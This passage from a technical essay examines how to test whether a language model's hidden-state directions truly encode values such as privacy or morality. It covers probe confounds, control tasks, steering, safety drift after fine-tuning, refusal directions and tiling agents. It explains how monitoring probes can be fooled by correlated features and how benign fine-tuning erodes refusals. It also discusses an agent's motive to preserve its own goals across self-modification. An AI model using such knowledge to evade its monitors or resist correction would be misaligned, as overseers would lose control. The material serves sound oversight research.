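where *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *s* is positive for texts with the concept and negative for the rest. The model itself doesn't change. The list *w* also defines a direction in the space of hidden states, the one in which the score rises fastest. A simpler way to find a direction is to average the hidden states of the texts with the concept and subtract the average for the texts without it.

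A probe's high accuracy on new texts shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose one activation is high exactly when a message comes from an employer, but has no effect on any later layer. A probe could use that activation to identify employers perfectly, even though the assistant's decisions about disclosure depend on something else.

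Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested whether two small Qwen2.5 models use the emotion information that a probe can read from their hidden states. They found directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger. A probe that used only a text's position along these directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 88.7% accuracy in one model and 90.7% in the other. They then removed the emotion directions from the hidden states and had the models classify the tweets themselves. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than it did after random changes of the same size. On film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. The models may have used the emotion information very little, or they may have had copies of it in other directions.

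### A probe that mixes harm with tone

Suppose a hidden state has two activations. The first is 1 if the text does harm and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the tone is angry and 0 if it is calm. In the training texts, harm and anger always occur together. A probe averages the two activations and flags a text when the average exceeds 0.5.

| Text | In training? | Harm | Angry tone | Average | Flagged? |
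|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry threat to publish a patient's diagnosis | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Calm appointment reminder | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Calm message telling an employer the diagnosis | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| Angry complaint about the car park | no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | no |

The probe classifies every training text correctly but misses the calm disclosure, which scores exactly 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch it but would also flag the complaint. No threshold can separate the two because they have the same score.

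Training can easily produce this average. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same scores on the training texts, including a weight of 1 on harm and 0 on tone. Engineers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to stop a probe from fitting chance patterns in the data. With all the weight on harm, the penalty is 1² + 0² = 1. With an equal split, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, the lowest possible. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the equal split, and adding more texts of the same two kinds wouldn't change that.

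A clinic should expect this error, since most people who improperly disclose a diagnosis do it politely. The reply about Tuesdays on the oncology ward could be kind and still disclose a diagnosis.

### Accuracy on held-out texts

The weakest useful test is to try the probe on texts it wasn't trained on. Passing it rules out that the probe has only memorised its training examples, which is a risk when it has many weights and few examples.

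*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses Moral Foundations Theory, according to which human moral judgement draws on a few basic concerns. The study trained a separate probe for each of six concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The main model, OLMo-2 1B, has 2,048 activations per layer, so each probe had 2,049 parameters, including the constant, to learn from 32 pairs of sentences. Each pair contained a moral sentence and a neutral one matched for length, structure and topic.

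Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 64 points, even if their labels are random, so perfect training accuracy would be meaningless. On held-out sentences, every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. But there were only 16 such sentences per foundation, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the scores only as a sign that the foundations are easy to decode.

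Held-out texts usually come from the same source as the training texts and have the same confounds, so the probe that averages harm and tone would score 100% on them too.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning a shortcut that works on held-out texts. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels parts of speech, which may learn that "walk" is a verb without using information about the word's role in the sentence.

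To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each distinct word a random label, keeping that label wherever the word appears, and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

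A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what the hidden state represents.

A control has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it reach the right answer without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe might have learned only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. The original probes did better than this control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

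The clinic could adapt this. If most of its unacceptable disclosures went to employers, a probe might learn only to recognise employers. An engineer can shuffle the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" among the employer cases, do the same among the doctor cases, and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. Shuffling keeps the share of unacceptable disclosures for each kind of recipient but removes any other pattern in the labels. If the second probe predicts its shuffled labels as well as the original predicts the real ones, the original was probably recognising only the kind of recipient.

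High selectivity doesn't prove that a representation genuinely encodes the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that it does. The probe that mixes harm with tone would score 100% on the real task and about 50% on random labels, which is the highest selectivity a balanced yes-or-no task allows, even though half of its score comes from tone. Low selectivity doesn't prove that a property is absent either, because hidden states may contain enough detail about each word for a probe to recover even random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe predicted random labels with 74.5% accuracy, although the paper's other tests suggested that this kind of probe learned little by itself.

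### New domains and languages

Testing a probe on a different kind of text rules out shortcuts specific to the training set, such as its writer's favourite phrase. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on plain statements and tested them on short stories about moral dilemmas. The probes' directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs. The original thresholds did not carry over well, and the authority and loyalty probes performed close to chance with them.

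For example, suppose neutral statements score 0.2 and moral ones 0.8, with the threshold at 0.5. If storytelling adds 0.7 to every score, neutral stories score 0.9 and moral ones 1.5. The probe still ranks moral stories above neutral ones, but it flags both because both scores exceed the threshold. A safe set needs a boundary as well as a direction, so a clinic that moved a barrier from emails to telephone transcripts would have to recalibrate it.

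A more demanding comparison uses texts that other people wrote and labelled. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and their seven instruction-trained versions. For each of five foundations (excluding liberty), they averaged the hidden states for about 200 one-sentence scenes and subtracted the average for scenes that broke only a social convention. They then used these differences to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, without showing the models the labels.

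In all seven base models, posts with a foundation's label scored higher on average along that foundation's direction than comparison posts did. The separation is small, although Yu and colleagues call the alignment with human judgement robust. A randomly chosen labelled post scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post about 56% of the time for loyalty and 61% for authority (medians across models), where guessing would give 50%. The best model averaged 66%. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers picked the layer that best separated these same posts. The scores are too noisy for a clinic to use them to block individual messages.

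Directions also depend on the texts used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the six directions in a 7-billion-parameter model from 30 scenes that psychologists had published, and the cosines between the new and original directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Two random directions in that model typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the agreement isn't chance, but two good estimates of the same direction should have a cosine much closer to 1. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low values to having only five scenes per foundation. Some of the agreement may come from similarities among the foundations. Comparing the care direction from one set with the loyalty direction from the other would help test this.

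Both studies used English texts, and Yu and colleagues say it is unclear how their results apply to other languages. The clinic would need translated cases, checked by people who speak the language, to rule out that the variable depends on particular English words. These cases still wouldn't rule out a dependence on tone, because an angry tone can carry over in translation.

### Separating the value from its neighbours

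If a confound accompanies the value in every text, a probe that detects the confound will pass every test so far. To rule this out, the tester has to find or write texts that contain one without the other. For harm and angry tone, these are calm but harmful disclosures and angry but harmless complaints. Adding both to the training set forces the probe to give harm more weight than tone, because otherwise it would misclassify at least one of the four combinations of harm and tone.

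The tester should report results for each of the four kinds of message separately, because overall accuracy can hide failures on a rare kind. In a sample of 1,000 messages with 100 disclosures, five of them calm, the faulty probe misses all five calm disclosures and makes no other mistakes, so its overall accuracy is 99.5%.

Reblitz-Richardson looked for this problem by comparing the directions of the six foundation probes. The cosines between them would be near 1 if all six probes had learned the same "this is about morality" signal, and near 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. The average cosine was 0.26, so the directions are distinct but overlap somewhat.

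To see whether any six concepts would share as much, the study built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. The average rose to 0.53 when all six probes used one common set of neutral sentences instead of matched twins, because every direction then pointed away from the same sentences. An engineer who skipped the matching could mistake this similarity for a deep connection between the concepts.

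The six moral directions may still share emotional charge rather than moral content, because sentences about cruelty, cheating and betrayal are upsetting as well as moral. The non-moral probes can't settle this, because only the sentiment probe concerns emotion and there is no second emotion probe to compare it with. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control but did not run it. It would build probes for emotional but non-moral sentences, matched with neutral twins in the same way. Such sentences might describe grief after a natural death or delight at good weather. If their directions aligned with what the moral directions share, it would be wrong to call that shared component "moral".

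Yu and colleagues checked their scenes with a program that rates the sentiment of words from −1 to 1. The comparison scenes, which were about social conventions, averaged 0.01, while the averages for the five moral categories ranged from −0.19 for authority to 0.21 for loyalty. Since the moral scenes were not all more negative than the comparison scenes, they are unlikely to share a negative tone. But authority and loyalty each differ from the comparison scenes by 0.20, which is large given that scores within a category typically vary by 0.13 to 0.31, so the direction for each of these two categories could still contain its own tone.

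Another check is whether the foundations relate to one another as the theory predicts. The theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group, which protects individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another, which binds groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this grouping, but the test could hardly have found any. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have a *p*-value of 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the main model, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten.

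The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. But in Yu and colleagues' study, sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, loyalty and authority almost coincided in all 14, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. The two studies used different models, comparison texts and measures, so their results don't refute each other. Still, an engineer who extracted an "authority" direction from one of Yu and colleagues' models would also have extracted much of "loyalty".

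### Changing the hidden state

The strongest test is to change the model's hidden state along a direction while the model runs, and observe its behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, and ablation removes the component along it. If the intended behaviour changes and little else does, the direction affects what the model does, which no probe can establish.

The result depends on what "little else" includes. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compared models' ratings of morality and grammar with people's ratings, and models' ratings of what objects are worth with retail prices. People's ratings of a sentence's grammar were almost unrelated to the morality of what it described (a correlation of 0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with people's moral ratings. It gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning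 children at a rest stop a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. GPT-5.4 nano hardly made this mistake, but it rated objects as less valuable when they appeared in immoral scenes.

Cho and colleagues then intervened on the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B. Removing it once had no reliable effect, so they subtracted it twice, which reverses the hidden state along that direction. The correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68, while its ratings of unrelated matters, such as the sizes of animals, didn't change. But its grammar ratings improved, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The team would have missed these side effects if they had checked only the moral and unrelated ratings. Other side effects may be harmful, so the clinic should look for them among the concepts closest to privacy,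 such as secrecy, politeness and willingness to help.

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models by adding or subtracting each foundation's direction, at up to 20% of the hidden state's usual length, and had each model rate items in a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose nearly linearly with the amount added. They had tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest line that met their criteria, so this means that at least one layer worked in each of those combinations.

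The reported slopes imply that the strongest push raised the score by about 0.28 points in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B and 0.52 in the instruction-trained Mistral-7B, but by only 0.03 in Mistral's base version. Each direction was scored on its own foundation's items, so a direction that made a model choose higher numbers for every question would produce the same straight line.

A second experiment did correct for that habit, using a different questionnaire about values and a direction running from authority to care. Theoretical predictions of which values should rise and which should fall were right in 64 of 84 cases, although some cases overlap because the broader values are averages of narrower ones. Predictions about the models' stated political views were right in only 4 of 14 cases.

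Yu and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Across 11 models, steering within the main range lowered scores by at most 2.25 percentage points, but doubling the steering strength lowered one model's score by 5.2 points. One model got only 26% right before steering, barely above guessing, so its score had almost no room to fall. They acknowledge that they did not comprehensively measure changes in refusals, bias or toxic language, which would matter more to a clinic than changes in general knowledge.

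An intervention also needs a comparison with random directions, since steering a model in almost any direction can change its answers. Khan and colleagues tested 50 random directions, and the most effective one changed the models' sentiment judgements more than their direction from negative to positive emotions did. After they removed patterns common in neutral text, the emotion direction had a larger effect than any of the random ones. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a foundation's direction disturbed text about that foundation more than text about the others, but calls the result preliminary because the experiment had no random control.

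### Why a working lever may have the wrong name

A direction can control a behaviour without representing the value that the behaviour serves. Similarly, pressing a car's brake pedal reliably increases the distance to the vehicle in front, but the pedal's position doesn't represent that distance.

The mixture of harm and tone would pass a simple steering test. Suppose the assistant's tendency to refuse rises linearly with the harm activation and depends on nothing else. Moving the hidden state by 1 along a pure harm direction raises that activation by 1. Moving it the same distance along the mixture raises harm by 1/√2, about 0.71, and angry tone by the same amount. The tendency to refuse therefore still rises linearly along the mixture, with a slope only 29% smaller. A researcher who measured only refusals would have no reason to suspect that tone was involved.

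A direction can even be unrelated to the value. Suppose an engineer finds a direction that halves the number of diagnoses the clinic's assistant discloses, and calls it "privacy". It may only make the answers shorter. The engineer can tell the two apart by testing requests where protecting privacy and being brief require different behaviour.

| Request | If the direction represents privacy | If it represents brevity |
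|---|---|---|
| An employer asks for a diagnosis | Fewer disclosures | Fewer disclosures |
| A patient asks for her full record | No change | Shorter, with details missing |
| A visitor asks for directions to the ward | No change | Shorter |

If the answers to the patient and the visitor stay the same, the engineer can rule out brevity. Ruling out a reluctance to talk to employers about anything would require another row, such as one in which an employer asks for the opening hours. As with the number series, the engineer can rule out only the rival interpretations that someone has thought of.

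Successful steering also does not validate the labels that researchers give to smaller components. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each moral foundation, they steered with the ten features closest to its direction. In 17 of 20 cases, this had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself. GPT-5.1 proposed descriptions of such features from the texts that activated them most, and people checked the descriptions. But in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features listed under fairness include one for the quality of scientific evidence, and those under authority include one for mentions of assistants, such as an assistant professor.

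A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. The engineer may have chosen the wrong layer, or the model may also store the same information elsewhere. The second possibility could explain why Cho and colleagues had to reverse the moral direction instead of just removing it.

### Building ethics into the representations

The moral-foundation studies looked for values in models that nobody had designed to represent them. Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, proposes designing models that do. The proposal defines a "moral problem space", *M*, in which different points stand for morally different cases, and a function that places each case in it:

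ε : S × I × A → M

*S* contains the situations, *A* the possible actions, and *I* the social background, such as norms and habits the system has learned. Another function, *f*, assigns a number to each point of *M*, and the system may take an action only if that number exceeds a threshold.

In a language model, one version of *M* would be an extra layer attached to the last hidden state. Engineers would first train only this layer, on material such as philosophy, legal reasoning and labelled dilemmas, then gradually let the training change the rest of the model. The first stage resembles training a probe and has the same confounds. Waldner recognises that a system could represent moral categories without acting on them, so the layer must also restrict the system's actions.

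Waldner treats theories about the nature of morality as hypotheses about what researchers will find in models. If there are objective moral facts, as realists hold, the same moral directions should recur in models of different sizes and designs. Directions that changed with every training run would count against realism. If morality is relative to culture, representations should form reproducible clusters by culture, and the absence of such clusters would count against relativism.

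Waldner would accept a representation only if at least two independent methods agree on it and interventions confirm it. The evidence so far is mixed. Reblitz-Richardson's probe directions agreed fairly well with directions found by subtracting averages, with cosines of 0.67 to 0.72. But both methods used the same sentences, so they could share a confound. A third method agreed poorly with the probes, perhaps because it had too few sentences. Even directions that recurred in every model would be weak support for moral realism, since the models learn from similar text and could all have learned the same association between wrongdoing and anger.

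Any candidate for *M* must also meet four general requirements: intervening on it changes moral behaviour predictably, it survives new data and mild further training, people can understand what an edit does, and using it as a constraint reduces misbehaviour. But if most harmful texts were angry, the mixture of harm and tone could meet all four and still miss every harmful disclosure written calmly. The representation must therefore also separate the value from whatever usually accompanies it.

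Waldner hopes that a space with many dimensions will be harder to exploit than a single score, but leaves the question open. The function *f* makes this less likely, because it reduces every point to one number before the system acts, and the system could learn to raise that number in ways nobody intended.

Evidence against the proposal as a whole is harder to define. *M* includes every distinction that could matter morally, so no experiment can show that it doesn't exist, and Waldner would accept several versions if each passed. In a fair trial, the researchers would specify beforehand the models and languages, the smallest effect that counts, the side effects they will measure, and how many calm disclosures the moral layer may miss before they reject it.

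## Keeping the encoding intact while the system learns or changes

Waldner wants a moral representation to survive mild further training. A clinic that retrains its assistant every month needs every encoding it relies on to do the same. The most ambitious solution would be to find a quantity that training can't change and encode the value in it. Idealised training does leave some quantities unchanged, but they are unsuitable for encoding values.

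### What training conserves

Take a network with only two weights, *u* and *v*, which turns an input *x* into

f(x) = uvx

The loss *L* measures how far the outputs are from their targets. It depends on the weights only through their product, so let L′ be its slope with respect to *uv*. Under gradient flow, an idealisation in which training moves the weights smoothly downhill instead of in steps,

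du/dt = −v L′

dv/dt = −u L′

The rate of change of u² − v² is then

2u(du/dt) − 2v(dv/dt) = −2uvL′ + 2uvL′ = 0

So u² − v² keeps its starting value, whatever the training data.

Suppose that for x = 1 a positive output means "withhold the diagnosis" and a negative one means "disclose it". At (u, v) = (2, 1) the output is 2 and the conserved quantity is 4 − 1 = 3. At (2, −1) the output is −2, but the conserved quantity is still 3. Training the network by gradient flow on the single example x = 1 with a target of −2 moves it from the first point to the second. Along the way, *v* falls from 1 through 0 to −1, while *u* dips from 2 to about 1.73 and returns to 2. The conserved quantity stays at 3 throughout, even though the output changes from "withhold" to "disclose".

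The law comes from a symmetry of the weights, since doubling *u* and halving *v* leaves the output unchanged. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues proved a general version in *Neural Mechanics* (2020). Their result resembles the Noether theorem that moral gauge theory appeals to. Under gradient flow, each smooth symmetry of the loss that meets a technical condition has its own conserved quantity. Depending on the symmetry, this can be a sum of weights, a sum of their squares, or a difference of squares like the one above. Unlike swapping two patients' names, which changes a network's input, these symmetries change its weights.

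*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) defines a conservation law as a function of the weights that gradient flow keeps constant for every dataset. A learned value can't be conserved in this sense, because if no dataset could change a verdict, the network could never have learned that verdict from data. For example, a verdict isn't conserved if training on a dataset with all the labels reversed would change it.

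A more useful law is also unlikely to be found. Marcotte and colleagues show how to count the independent laws a network has. The example has two weights, and its gradient always points along the line through (v, u), so it can have only one independent law. For several standard kinds of small network, Marcotte and colleagues found no laws beyond those already known. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) extended this analysis to the attention layers of language models. With a single attention head, every law is again built from differences between products of weights. With several heads, they found similar laws but don't know whether there are more.

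### How ordinary training breaks the laws

Even these laws hold exactly only for gradient flow. Engineers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate λ. It adds −λu to the first equation and −λv to the second, so the rate of change of u² − v² is no longer zero but −2λ(u² − v²). Starting from 3,

u² − v² = 3e^(−2λt)

With λ = 0.1, the quantity falls to 1.10 at t = 5 and 0.41 at t = 10. Kunin and colleagues derived equations of this kind for VGG-16, a large image network, and their predictions matched its training almost perfectly.

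Real training also moves in steps. With a squared-error loss, one step of size η multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(L′)². In the example, L′ starts at 4, the gap between the output of 2 and the target of −2. A step of size 0.1 changes the weights to (1.6, 0.2) and lowers u² − v² from 3 to 2.52, while a step of size 0.01 lowers it only to 2.995. For training on random batches, Marcotte and colleagues prove that the average drift after *k* steps is at most a constant times *k*η² if the gradients stay bounded.

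If the steps are large enough, the weights overshoot and oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies this in the same two-weight network. In its equations, u² − v² moves towards zero while the weights oscillate along one direction, but generally doesn't reach it before the oscillation ends.

Many language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step. Marcotte and colleagues found by computation that, under a simplified version of Adam, two-layer linear networks have no conservation laws except in the two-weight case, where |u| − |v| is constant. This difference equals 1 at both (2, 1) and (2, −1), so it doesn't detect the reversal either.

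A designer who wants part of a system to stay the same therefore has to exclude that part from training. The clinic's gate is ordinary code outside the model, so retraining the model can't alter it. Any part that does change needs another check.

### Re-checking after an update

An update can invalidate only part of the evidence for an encoding, so the clinic can save effort by checking what the update changed.

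| What changed | What may have failed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's code | Preservation | The proof |
| The classifier that sets `disclosed` | Grounding | Tests on labelled conversations |
| The model whose hidden state a barrier reads | Grounding, and the effect of steering | Probe tests, interventions and adapted attacks |
| The clinic's services, or what patients expect | Meaning | Patients' judgements of new cases |

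Developers need to compare each new version with the original as well as with the version before it. Suppose the clinic accepts any update that lowers accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Ten updates that each lower it by 1.5 points would all pass, but together they would lower it by 15 points.

The clinic also needs to run the check after updates that look harmless. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of benign data, such as mathematics, code and medical questions. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less often than before. The size of the drop was hard to predict from the data alone. Training on code lowered the refusal rate by 64.5 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B but by only 0.3 in Qwen3-4B.

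The results also differed between benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. A team that ran only HarmBench could have approved a model that it would have rejected after running AdvBench.

General safety tests can miss a loss of fairness as easily as a loss of privacy. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, then tried to repair the damage this caused by editing the assistant's weights and steering its hidden state.

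| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 91.5% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Adversarial fair-lending prompts refused | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Responses that leaked bias, such as citing sex or religion | 66.7% | 95.8% | 83.3% |
| Decision-quality score | 0.341 | 0.524 | 0.622 |

The general refusal rate fell by only four points, while biased justifications became almost universal. After the repair, the assistant refused harmful requests more often than the original did, but it still gave more biased justifications. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test may have had only 24 prompts, and the fall from 8.3% to zero may reflect only two answers. The rise in bias is too large to dismiss as an effect of a small sample. A lender that promises not to decide by sex or religion should test for those biases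 after every update.

Other measurements also show that damage can be selective. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), fine-tuning on code increased a model's stereotype bias, and fine-tuning on medical questions generally lowered its score on a test of truthfulness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes models whose behaviour changed so unevenly after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice that a single overall score would not have shown the change.

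A model may have drifted even if it still does its job well. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), applying only a quarter of a fine-tuning update raised the measured safety drift in Korean by 4.0 points, with no detectable fall in the model's score on its own task. The full update raised drift by 14.1 points, while random changes to the weights of the same size had no detectable effect on it. The direction of the change therefore mattered, so the clinic can't judge an update by its size.

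The problem also arises when an old model is replaced with a new one instead of being fine-tuned. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracks four families of open models across releases. Scores on the fairness-related tests varied most, with a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points per release, compared with 7.5 for the safety-related tests. According to the paper, these benchmark scores are only proxies for fairness and safety.

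### When the representation moves

A barrier or probe refers to particular directions in a model's hidden state, and training can change what those directions represent. Much of the research concerns the refusal direction, along which a model's hidden states differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that this direction drifted during fine-tuning in all three models studied. Most of the drift happened early, and it was strong in the layers nearest the output.

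*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which fine-tuning might weaken refusal. Harmful requests may stop producing hidden states in the region that triggers refusal, the region itself may change shape, or the new task may push the weights along the same directions that refusal depends on. In the first case, a barrier defined before fine-tuning may score harmful requests as safe even though its formula hasn't changed.

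The effect of a rotation depends on what the probe is used for. Suppose harm in a message used to add 1 to an activation *h*₁, which the probe reads, and after training it adds 1 in a direction 30° away. Harm now adds cos 30°, about 0.87, to *h*₁ and 0.5 to another activation, which the probe ignores. If nothing else has changed, harmful messages score 0.87 and harmless ones 0, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them.

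Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much the same in practice. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model (distillation). The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' accuracy barely fell. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, which the probes had never seen, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

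On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could achieve, more than the 82% to 86% implied by the angles alone. Some of the rotation was probably in directions the probes didn't read. Directions that had nothing to do with safety, such as the one for long prompts, rotated by similar amounts. An engineer who sees a 30° rotation should therefore test the old probe before discarding it.

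The threshold was less reliable than the ranking. At their default setting, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A clinic that checked only AUC would conclude that nothing had changed, even though its assistant was turning away many more patients who asked such questions. The threshold therefore needs recalibrating for each new model, as well as for each new kind of text.

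Tsatsos tested only successors that came directly from the base model the probe was trained on. Switching to an unrelated model is harder, because its activations may not correspond to the old ones. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) notes that such a switch typically requires new labelled examples, and explores using unlabelled text to match the two models instead. The methods that matched the models' activations most closely were not the ones that transferred probes best. The clinic should keep its labelled conversations, because it can use them to test a probe on any model.

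A controller that steers the model also needs a direction that still changes behaviour and a layer where adding that direction has an effect. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can move the layer and token position where researchers find the refusal direction. In one medical model, the layer had to be found again, but the original model's direction still worked. Adding it at the new layer reduced the score for successful attacks by GCG, an automated attack method, from 31 to 4.

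### Agents that rewrite themselves

In all these cases people make the update and decide whether to accept it. An AI agent that designs its own successor would have to judge for itself whether the successor keeps its values.

An agent would at least have a motive to preserve its goals, because it judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. If it wants to keep diagnoses private, it will expect a successor without that goal to disclose more of them, so it will reject the change. However, an agent that wants to preserve a goal may not be able to, and it also needs to know which part of the goal to preserve.

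Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, illustrates the second problem with an imaginary planet where one political faction wants everyone to drive on the right and another wants everyone to drive on the left. Both factions want to reduce accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A well-designed traffic controller would keep the goal of reducing accidents and choose the side according to the evidence. If its final goal were "drive on the right", it would keep that goal even if the left turned out to be safer. More generally, Yudkowsky wants an AI to avoid "blindly following a definition that has outlived the intent of the programmers". This requires more than preserving a formula, because the programmers' intent isn't written down in a form the AI can prove things about.

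In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a narrower problem, in which the goal is a fixed formula. Their agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor of the same design, which could build another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. This is the tiling agents problem. The agent has to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
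2. The successor may be more capable, so the agent can't predict every proof it will find.
3. The agent therefore needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
4. The agent itself uses T, so it has to prove this principle in T.

Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, blocks the last step. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", T also proves P. For example, P could be "sending every diagnosis to every employer is safe". If T could prove, for every action, that the action is safe whenever T proves it safe, then T would prove P and the safety of every other action, which would make T useless as a test of safety.

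The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, which says "if T proves S, then P". Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P".

1. If T proves S, it also proves P. T can confirm that it has proved S, and S then gives P.
2. T can carry out that argument itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then P". But that sentence is S, so T has proved S.
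4. By step 1, T proves P.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a *weaker* theory. For instance, an agent that assumes everything provable in ordinary arithmetic is true can build a successor that reasons only in ordinary arithmetic. But that successor has to build a still weaker one, so an agent that starts with 100 levels of trust runs out after 100 generations.

The obstacle affects fewer systems than it may seem to. When the clinic replaces its gate, it can prove directly from the new code that no message gets out without consent. It doesn't need to assume that all provable statements are true, because the gate doesn't choose its actions by searching for proofs. An agent could also keep a proof checker in place and let its successor act only on proofs that pass. This is possible because T can verify any particular proof, even though Löb's theorem prevents it from proving in advance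 that all statements it can prove are true.

Later work recovered some of that promise by weakening it or adding assumptions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed replacing the fixed number of levels with an unspecified one, so that an agent and its successor can use the same theory. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a version of "if it is provable, it is true" into HOL4, a program for checking proofs, by assuming that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. Mathematicians can't prove that assumption from the usual axioms.

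Scott Garrabrant and colleagues took another route in 2016 with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor comes to trust its own future judgement. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, then under that supposition it gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more now. This trust avoids contradiction because it is approximate. The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and it concerns beliefs rather than goals.

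These results would help an agent pass on its original formula for safety. If that formula is wrong, for example because its authors forgot about unconscious patients, perfect tiling passes the mistake to every later generation.

### Whether values should stay fixed

Spizzirri's argument against closed specifications suggests leaving values open to change. Maximum entropy morality, proposed in August 2026, goes further in this direction than most proposals. It would fix the conditions people need to keep thinking about morality and let most other values change as people learn.

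The AI system would assign a probability to each of many moral views. When an argument or experience counts against one view, the system makes the smallest change that accounts for it. Suppose three views have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and new evidence lowers the third to 10%. The smallest change, by the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, raises the other two to 56.25% and 33.75%. This keeps their ratio at 5 to 3, which the system shouldn't change because the evidence doesn't bear on how those two views compare. The system should also avoid giving a probability of zero to any view it still considers possible, because no later evidence could then raise that probability.

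A set of constraints surrounds this process. Among other things, the system must:

- avoid closing off possible futures irreversibly without extremely strong reasons
- record how and why values changed, so that people can challenge a change or undo it
- prevent any single agent from dominating the rest
- guarantee basic rights to everyone whose welfare counts today
- leave people able to reach their own moral conclusions without manipulation.

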